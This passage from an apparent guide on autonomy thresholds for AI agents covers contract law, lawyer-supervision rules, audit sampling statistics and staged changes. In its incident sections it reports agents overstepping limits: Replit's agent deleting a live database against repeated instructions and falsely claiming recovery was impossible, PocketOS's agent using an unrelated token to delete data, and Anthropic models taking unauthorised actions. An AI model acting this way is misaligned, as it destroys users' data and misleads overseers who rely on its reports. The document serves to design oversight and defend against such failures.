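- Some didn't recognise a clause without its usual name. A sentence promising a client access to staff "no less favorable" than other customers get is a most-favoured-nation clause. One tool found it, one extracted something irrelevant and the others found nothing.
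- On a contract with a single marked change, one tool reported many changes that nobody had made, and another couldn't tell the new text from the old.
- Asked to amend a clause to meet several requirements, the tools mostly pasted in the standard text.

Lawyers make such errors too. The hardest extraction question asked for 40 items from three credit agreements. The lawyers found 39.2% of them, and the best tool found 61.7%.

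*ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 models on copying out the exact text of clauses in 41 risk categories. The open-source models were more likely than the commercial ones to wrongly answer that a contract had no relevant clause, which is the error a deployer should fear most. In a September 2025 comparison by the research group LegalBenchmarks.ai, lawyers produced a reliable first draft in about 57% of 30 drafting tasks, and the best AI tool did so in about 73%. Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested legal research, and a tool that does this well may still overlook a clause in a contract. On its 200 questions, all four AI products scored above the lawyers and within four points of each other, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

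None of these tests measured whether an agent should accept a clause on a particular company's behalf, which depends on that company's playbook. The deployer has to test this on its own past agreements.

### Who is bound when software agrees?

A company that uses an agent is normally bound by what the agent agrees to. In the United States, the main law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, and the federal E-SIGN Act applies alongside it. Under the uniform act, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions, and an electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The law attributes the agent's action to its user, as it would an order placed by a stock-control program.

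The act's special rule on errors protects individuals who deal with an agent, not the company that deploys one. Suppose a woman mistakenly orders 100 chairs instead of 10 from a company's sales agent. She can cancel if the agent gave her no chance to correct the order, provided she reports the mistake promptly, follows reasonable instructions for returning the chairs and has not benefited from them. A confirmation screen would give her a chance to correct the order, so she would lose this right to cancel.

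If the company's own agent makes the mistake, the ordinary law of mistake usually applies. The company can generally escape the contract only if the other side had reason to know of the mistake or caused it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Even then, the company can't escape if it took on the risk of such mistakes. A court might well find that it did so by letting an agent accept clauses that nobody read.

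The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) wrote similar rules into its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024 (UN Information Service, 2024). A model law is a template that has no force until a country enacts it. Under this one, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it, and a company can't disown its system's action merely because the outcome was unexpected.

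An optional article makes a narrow exception for actions that the system's user could not reasonably have expected. The other side may not rely on such an action if it knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. The exception would probably cover an agent's sale of a $40,000 licence for $4, but probably not its acceptance of a five-year exclusivity clause, which looks like an ordinary concession.

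The model law also lets the two sides agree on a procedure for deciding whose action counts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of standard terms for businesses that contract through automated systems. The European Law Institute has not yet adopted the terms.

A company can also be liable for what its software tells people, even without a new contract. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after he had travelled, which contradicted a page on the airline's website. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate,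 and ordered it to pay about C$812 including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but they are likely to find its reasoning persuasive. An agent that answers a supplier's question about what a clause means could create the same liability, so the threshold for sending messages should cover explanations as well as drafts.

### What lawyers must check

Lawyers who use an agent have duties that other staff don't. In July 2024 the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 advised that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not reread them all if they have already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of the contracts and found them accurate. This is close to the testing that an action threshold needs, although the opinion doesn't specify how many contracts to compare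 or how many errors to tolerate.

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is stricter, holding lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". An agent may not make substantive legal determinations or act for a client without meaningful review by a lawyer, and it may not send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. Taken literally, the guidance rules out checking only a sample of the agent's work. A California lawyer should therefore treat every clause the agent "accepts" as a proposal until a lawyer has approved the agreement.

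From January 1, 2027, a California statute will also provide that a lawyer "shall not delegate the practice of law" to generative AI and must take reasonable steps to verify what it produces (California Courts Newsroom, *California lawmakers pass bill governing lawyers' use of AI*, 2026). In the law firm Holland & Knight's view, AI may still help with drafting, correspondence and the evaluation of documents, while the lawyer remains responsible for the legal judgement (cited in Carolino, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, 2026).

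Florida may draw a firmer line. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reported in December that a proposed opinion from the state's bar would prohibit agents from negotiating claims or doing anything that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. Under that opinion, an agent might still be allowed to accept an approved clause word for word, but probably not to choose between two fallbacks. According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), Oregon's bar concluded that when an agent takes on new clients, the lawyer supervises the company that provides the agent, since the agent itself isn't an "assistant" under the rules. A lawyer who follows this approach needs a contract that requires the provider to give notice before it changes the model.

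These rules apply to lawyers, so they do not cover a purchasing department that runs an agent on its own company's contracts. They do cover an in-house lawyer who oversees that agent.

### Garfield, an AI-based law firm

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield, the first firm there to provide its services solely through AI. Garfield began by helping businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. It doesn't review contracts, but the conditions of its authorisation are a useful model because the SRA had to decide what such a system may do alone.

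An agent may do very little alone. The system takes a step only when the client has approved it. It may not propose case law, where AI systems are prone to inventing sources, the Law Gazette reported. The SRA, which took eight months to grant approval, required closer oversight of claims in the launch phase and holds named solicitors responsible for everything the system produces. The firm must carry insurance, as every regulated law firm must.

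The ban on proposing case law is the easiest of these conditions to test, because a program can search each letter for case citations. Client approval is a weaker safeguard, because a business owner can tell whether a customer owes £3,000 but may not notice that a letter claims the wrong rate of interest. In contract review, it would protect clients even less, because many wouldn't recognise an uncapped promise to cover losses as a problem.

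## How are thresholds audited, and how are they changed after a failure?

An auditor checks a threshold by replaying logged decisions and by judging a sample of the agent's actions, including ones that nobody questioned. After a failure, the deployer has to find out why the wrong action passed the threshold before changing it. Lowering the limit fixes only one of several possible causes. It would not have helped in the best-documented agent failures of 2025 and 2026, where the agent had more access than its users intended.

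### What to log

The log should let an auditor work out which rule applied to each action and whether the software followed it. Here is an invented entry for one payment by the invoice agent:

| Item | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The invoice, order and delivery record, as they stood at the time | Whether the agent had the facts it needed |
| Version | Model, instructions and tools in use | Whether errors began with an update |
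| Proposed action | Pay supplier 417 $1,850 | Whether the proposal matched the invoice |
| Score | 96% confidence | Whether scores match accuracy |
| Rule | Version 7: pay alone up to $2,000 | Whether the software applied the rule in force |
| Decision | Paid alone at 10:42 | Whether the decision follows from the rule |
| Reviewer | None (otherwise the name, what they saw and how long they took) | Whether an approval was a real check |
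| Outcome | Duplicate; supplier refunded it on May 9 | Whether the action was right |

The auditor can replay the rule exactly, because $1,850 is below $2,000 and must always lead to the same decision. Replaying the model is harder, because it may produce a different answer on a second run and its developer may have withdrawn the version used. The log therefore has to keep the model's original proposal.

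The company should also keep a record of the proposals that the system blocked. If an agent tried 30 times last month to pay more than its limit and was blocked each time, the company lost nothing, but it should find out why the agent kept trying.

The gateway between the agent and its tools should write the log to storage the agent can't edit. An agent's own account of what it did may be false, as a customer of Replit found in 2025. The auditor should compare the log with an independent record, such as the bank statement. A payment that appears on the statement but not in the log went around the gateway, so no threshold applied to it.

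### Which cases to sample

A person already reviews every escalated case, so auditors need to sample the cases the agent handled alone, especially those just under the limit, such as invoices between $1,500 and $2,000 when the limit is $2,000. Errors in this range help the company decide whether to move the limit. People who know the limit will also submit invoices just under it. If the number of invoices between $1,900 and $2,000 doubles after the rule takes effect, someone has probably learned of the limit.

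Auditors also need to sample cases far from the limit, because an agent can be confidently wrong about a small, ordinary-looking invoice. Searching for warning signs doesn't replace this sampling. When Anthropic searched about 141,000 stored test runs for cases where its models had broken into outside systems, it found three incidents but missed a set of runs that contained a fourth.

A few escalated cases are also worth reviewing to see whether the agent would have been right. Without this review, a deployer can't tell whether a threshold is too strict. Utah's reviewers, for example, judged 31% of one agent's escalations overly cautious.

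### How much does a sample detect?

Suppose an agent makes 2,000 payments in a month and 0.5% of them are wrong. An auditor who checks 100 at random has only about a 39% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.995^100). For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check about 600.

Sampling by risk can make the auditor much more likely to find an error without checking more payments. Say the company considers 200 of the 2,000 payments risky, because they are close to the limit or come from suppliers with new invoice templates. The auditor checks 70 of these and 30 of the other 1,800. The table shows the chance of finding at least one error if the overall error rate is still 0.5%.

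| Where the errors are | 100 checks at random | 100 checks weighted by risk |
|---|---|---|
| 70% among the risky payments | 39% | 92% |
| All among the routine payments | 39% | 15% |

Weighting an audit sample toward risky payments helps only if the deployer is right about which payments are risky. Random sampling doesn't depend on that guess, so the deployer should always choose part of the sample at random.

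An error rate from a weighted sample also needs to be corrected for the weighting. If the auditor finds two errors among the 70 risky payments checked and none among the 30 routine ones, the raw error rate is 2%. But each risky payment checked represents about three risky payments (200/70), so the corrected estimate is about six errors in 2,000 payments, or 0.3%. A single error among the routine payments checked would count as 60, so 30 checks give only a rough estimate for the 1,800 routine payments.

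Software should draw the audit sample after the agent has acted. If staff know in advance which payments an auditor will check, they may take more care over those.

### Control charts and repeated looks

Monthly samples can be slow to show that an agent has got worse. A control chart plots the number of errors in each period against a limit that ordinary variation rarely exceeds. If auditors check 1,000 actions a week and the accepted error rate is 0.5%, they expect five errors. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the average, so 12 or more errors set off an alarm. An agent that stays at 0.5% will set off a false alarm about once every three or four years. If its error rate doubles, each week has about a 30% chance of setting off the alarm, so the company would typically find out in about three weeks. A cumulative-sum chart, which carries excess errors over from one week to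 the next, detects small lasting increases sooner.

People also check the figures at unplanned times, particularly after bad news. Ordinary statistical tests assume a single look at a planned time, and *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that they no longer guarantee their stated false-alarm rate when the results influence when to stop. If an auditor repeats a test with a 5% false-alarm rate 20 times as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 25%.

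Some newer tests stay valid however often the auditor checks the results. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets, at fair odds, that the agent's error rate is above its limit. If the rate is within the limit, the balance has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so the auditor can check after every action and raise the alarm at $20. For a 1% limit, one possible bet triples the balance after each error and shrinks it by about 2% after each correct action. Three errors in the first 17 actions, or four in the first 72, would then raise the alarm.

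*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies the same idea to audits in which each result influences the choice of the next case, which is how auditors work in practice. An auditor who finds an error on one supplier's invoice can check more of that supplier's invoices, and stop at any point, without raising the chance of a false accusation above the stated level.

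Many outcomes, however, become known late. A company may not learn of a duplicate payment for two months, or of a bad contract clause for two years. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) studies what to monitor in the meantime. It distinguishes changes that make decisions worse from harmless changes, which should not trigger a costly intervention. If a supplier redesigns its invoices and the agent still reads them correctly, an alarm based only on their appearance would waste time. The paper also notes that tests designed for continuous monitoring had not yet been applied to judging whether an organisation has enough evidence about its own controls.

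### Conformal Selective Acting, step by step

Khosravi and Huo turn the gambler's account around. In their method, Conformal Selective Acting, the system bets that a cut-off is safe, and may use the cut-off only after winning enough. For their hospital example, with a 5% limit on released answers that fail an automatic check, the method works like this:

1. The hospital chooses 15 cut-offs on a risk score, from strict to loose, and gives each a tally of 1.
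2. The model answers a question, and the system scores the answer's risk. It releases the answer if the score is no higher than the cut-off in force. At the start there is no cut-off in force, so it releases nothing.
3. The automatic check runs on every answer, including those the system held back.
4. The system updates the tally of every cut-off that would have released this answer. It multiplies the tally by 1 + 0.05λ if the answer passed, and by 1 − 0.95λ if it failed. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier answers. It is (5% − the cut-off's failure rate so far)/0.9025, or zero if that rate is already above 5%.
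5. When a tally reaches 300, the system certifies that cut-off. From the next answer on, it uses the loosest certified cut-off.

The figure of 300 comes from the paper's default settings. A cut-off that stays unsafe has at most a 1 in 300 chance of ever reaching 300, so the chance of wrongly certifying any of the 15 cut-offs is at most 5%.

Proving that a cut-off is safe takes longer when the limit is stricter. If a cut-off has had no failures, each pass raises its tally by about 0.28%, so the tally needs roughly 2,060 passes in a row to reach 300. One failure cancels about 20 passes. With a 20% limit, the tally would reach 300 after about 95 passes in a row. Khosravi and Huo shorten the wait by starting the tallies with cases from before deployment.

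The hospital can save money by checking only released answers, and the guarantee still holds. But the tallies for looser cut-offs then stop updating, so the system can never loosen its cut-off.

Checking a random share of all answers also reduces the work. If the hospital checks one answer in ten, it counts each checked answer ten times. In a test on maths problems with a 40% limit on the failure rate, this delayed the first certification from about 70 answers to about 705. The final failure rate averaged 17.8%, but the running rate exceeded the limit at some point in 6 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 with full checking. The theorem allows for this because it guarantees the limit plus a margin. A hospital whose contract allows no margin should be more careful about checking only a share of answers.

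In the basic version, a certificate is permanent, which is dangerous if the model gets worse. Another version cancels every certificate at preset times and starts again. Khosravi and Huo estimate that each restart requires 100 to 400 extra answers, and they suggest restarting every 1,000 to 2,000 answers. Those figures can't work for a 5% limit if even a perfect record takes about 2,000 answers to certify. The hospital could start the tallies with old cases, but a restart is meant to discard that evidence.

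The method also protects people partly by not acting. In 16 tests with deliberately difficult orderings of cases, it never exceeded the limit, but in nine of them it released nothing. That is safe for a question-answering tool but a problem for a clinic whose patients are waiting.

It also relies on the check being right. When Khosravi and Huo randomly reversed 20% of the check's results in a simulation, the failure rate stayed within the limit, but the system released 35% of answers instead of 60%. A human reviewer's mistakes are rarely random. A reviewer who tends to approve bad proposals would make the agent look safer than it is, and the tallies would grow too fast.

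### Bad luck or a broken threshold?

A deployer that accepts a low error rate should expect some errors. If the accepted rate is 1 in 10,000 and the agent has taken 20,000 actions, the expected number of errors is two. The table shows how often larger numbers of errors would occur by chance if the true rate were still 1 in 10,000.

| Errors in 20,000 actions | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|
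| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 6 | 1.7% |

Three errors are therefore weak evidence that anything has changed, and five are fairly strong evidence. Even with five errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 5.8 per 10,000. If a company monitors 20 action classes, there is a 66% chance that at least one will show five or more errors even if all of them are performing as expected.

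These figures are valid only if the errors are independent. If all five came from one supplier's new template on the same morning, the company has found one fault and can infer very little from the table about the rest of the agent's work. Someone should investigate the cause of each serious error regardless of the count.

Some events should halt the agent after a single occurrence, whatever the statistics show. The clearest is an action that a hard limit should have made impossible, such as a $9,000 payment under a $2,000 limit, because even one proves that the control has failed. Another is serious, irreversible harm when the cause is unknown and the agent could repeat it.

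One event may well be bad luck, so the argument for halting in the second case rests on expected cost. A harm with an accepted rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once in 10,000 actions. But suppose that stopping the invoice agent for two days means reviewing 200 invoices by hand at $20 each, or $4,000 in total. If there is even a 10% chance that the fault would cause another $100,000 loss in those two days, carrying on costs $10,000 on average. Knight Capital kept its system trading while engineers looked for the fault, and the loss grew in the meantime.

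A halted agent should stop acting alone in the affected class, and people should be ready to take over the work. The deployer should write down the conditions for restarting it in advance, because pressure to restart grows as work piles up. Anthropic set such conditions in 2026 when it paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each team it had moved to other work had to meet security criteria before going back.

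### Why did the threshold fail?

Most failures have one of six causes, which call for different remedies:

| Cause | Evidence in the records | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The level was wrong | Errors cluster just inside the limit | Recalculate the level from measured error rates and costs |
| The rule measured the wrong quantity | Errors occur at every amount but share another feature, such as a new bank account | Add a rule for that feature |
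| Nothing enforced the limit | The action broke the rule and no software blocked it | Move the limit from the instructions into software, and narrow the agent's permissions |
| Someone split the action | Several small payments to one supplier add up to more than the limit | Limit the total as well as each payment |
| A reviewer approved it | An approval in the log, often within seconds | Send fewer requests, plant test errors, or forbid the action |
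| Conditions changed | Errors begin on a particular date | Go back to prior review and retest |

After a failure, it is best to check first whether the software applied the rule as written, because changing the rule won't help if the software didn't follow it. If the software did follow the rule, the next step is to check whether a person approved the action, and only then whether the rule itself was bad.

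Suppose an invoice agent with no check for duplicates pays a $1,900 bill twice. The accounts manager may want to cut the limit from $2,000 to $1,000. If that sends 300 more invoices to review each month, at a cost of $6,000, the agent can still pay a $900 bill twice. The extra work may also make reviewers miss errors they used to catch. The rule should also have included a check for an earlier payment with the same invoice number, which software can do for almost nothing.

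A failure can have several causes. For example, an agent might split a payment after an update, and a tired manager might approve the last part. The deployer should fix every cause, starting with any limit that wasn't enforced, because the other fixes depend on limits being enforced.

### Replit, Railway and Amazon

In July 2025, SaaStr, which runs a community for software founders, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr had told it not to make any changes, including eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr says the agent could reach the live data because the app used the same database for both testing and real use, which SaaStr hadn't realised.

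The agent also told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin then recovered it by hand, Fortune (2025) reported. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced within days that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, make data easier to restore, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Replit's documentation now describes a separate production database that opens in read-only mode in its database tool.

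Separating the databases is a hard limit that would probably have saved the data. SaaStr was less satisfied about its instruction to stop making changes, because it still saw no way to enforce it. Planning mode helps users who remember to switch it on, but it doesn't lock the code.

A similar deletion in April 2026 involved PocketOS, whose database ran on the cloud service Railway. The company's agent looked for an access token, a kind of password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The company's founder, quoted by The Daily WTF, said the token was created to add and remove web addresses, and that the company had no warning that it also allowed deletions. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the command, a single web request to delete a storage volume.

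Railway already had a threshold for deleting a volume. Customers who did so through its website had 48 hours to change their minds, but requests sent by software took effect at once. Railway recovered the data, then applied the 48-hour delay to both routes and began reassessing what each token may do, according to Tom's Hardware. The delay is a particularly good remedy because it makes deletion reversible, so it also protects against unforeseen mistakes by people and agents.

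The third case is disputed. In December 2025, an Amazon cost-reporting tool for cloud customers failed in one region. According to press reports summarised on the AI Incident Database's *Kiro* page, the interruption lasted about 13 hours and was caused by Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, which had allegedly deleted and rebuilt part of the system. Amazon denied that AI was the cause. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

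The dispute matters less for setting thresholds than it seems, because in both versions someone or something made a change that the permissions should have prevented. Amazon responded with safeguards that include mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Reviewers may approve too readily, so the deployer of a similar tool should also narrow the role's permissions.

All three cases fit "nothing enforced the limit" in the table above, but they don't show that this is the most common cause. Coding agents are widely used, and a deleted database is sudden and hard to hide, so these failures are more likely to be reported than an agent slightly overpaying suppliers for a year.

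Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a slower failure. An AI agent running a shop in Anthropic's office lost money in its first months, partly because employees talked it into selling goods well below cost. Anthropic then added a second agent to approve the first one's strategies. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder, which called the overall results mixed. A program that blocked any sale below cost would have been simpler and immune to persuasion.

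### Who may change a threshold?

Tightening a threshold should be easy and loosening it should be hard, because a mistake in loosening can do harm before anybody notices. A company could divide the authority like this:

| Change | Who may make it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Anyone on duty | Explain afterwards |
| Tighten a level | The manager of the work | Tell the threshold's owner the same day |
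| Loosen a level | The owner and a second person from outside the team | The agent has passed a test written beforehand |
| Add an action class or remove a hard limit | A senior officer | A full staged release |

The agent should have no access to the threshold settings, and the people whose queue would shrink shouldn't be able to loosen a threshold on their own. Each change needs its own log entry with the old value, the new value, the reason and the approvers' names. Otherwise an auditor can't tell which threshold applied on a given day.

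Tightening a threshold can also cause harm. A clinic that sends every prescription renewal to a doctor after one bad case may leave patients without tablets. The threshold's owner should therefore review an emergency change within a few days and either confirm it or reverse it through the normal procedure.

Evidence for loosening a threshold has to come from cases beyond it. To raise the invoice limit from $2,000 to $3,000, the company needs to know how well the agent handles invoices between those amounts. The manager already decides these, so the company can run the agent on them without letting it act and compare its decisions with the manager's.

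### What should trigger a new test?

A new model version is the most important trigger for a new audit, because it can introduce new errors even when it makes fewer overall. Suppose the old version gets 20 of 2,000 test invoices wrong and the new one gets 16 wrong, but the old version got 12 of those 16 right. The company built its rules around the old version's errors, so they may not catch the 12 new ones.

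Changes to the agent's instructions or tools, new kinds of cases and new laws should also trigger tests. A deployer that rents its model should use a fixed version where the developer offers one, so it can keep using the old version until the new one has passed.

When an AI system is updated often, a bad version will sooner or later pass its test by luck. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) addresses this problem for AI systems that run statistical analyses, such as comparing a generic drug with the original. Before each update, a validator runs the new version on simulated data in a range of scenarios where the correct finding is known. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the rate of false findings in each scenario, and deploys the update only if every bound is below a set level. This rule limits the chance, across all updates, of ever deploying a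 version whose true rate of false findings is above that level.

A company can get a similar guarantee by dividing the risk it accepts among its updates. If it accepts a 5% chance of ever installing a bad version, it can allow 2.5% for the first update, 1.25% for the second, and so on. To show an error rate below 1%, the first update then needs 368 cases without an error, and the tenth needs 988. The number of cases grows slowly enough to be practical for invoices, but a small clinic may prefer to update less often.

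### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have faced the same conflict between safety and frequent updates. If every change to an AI device needed a new application, manufacturers would put off useful improvements. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can instead include a plan in its original application that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

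The plan doesn't cover every change the manufacturer might later want to make. The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

A deployer can write a similar plan for a threshold. Here is one for the invoice agent:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Raise the payment limit from $2,000 to $3,000 |
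| Test | 1,600 new invoices of $2,000 to $3,000, with at most three serious errors |
| Introduction | Every payment above $2,000 checked within a day for the first month |
| Possible effects | A larger loss per error; fewer invoices for the manager to review |
| Reversal | Back to $2,000 after a fourth serious error |
| Not covered | New payees, changes to bank details, and the daily cap |

Whoever approves the plan makes the difficult decision of what counts as a pass before there are any results to argue about. The owner can then raise the limit the same day the agent passes, and nobody has to be talked out of raising it if the agent fails. Doctronic's original agreement with Utah also set out its stages in advance, but it had no numerical pass mark, which left that decision for later.

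The plan excludes the daily cap, so raising the payment limit doesn't increase the total that the agent can pay out between two checks.
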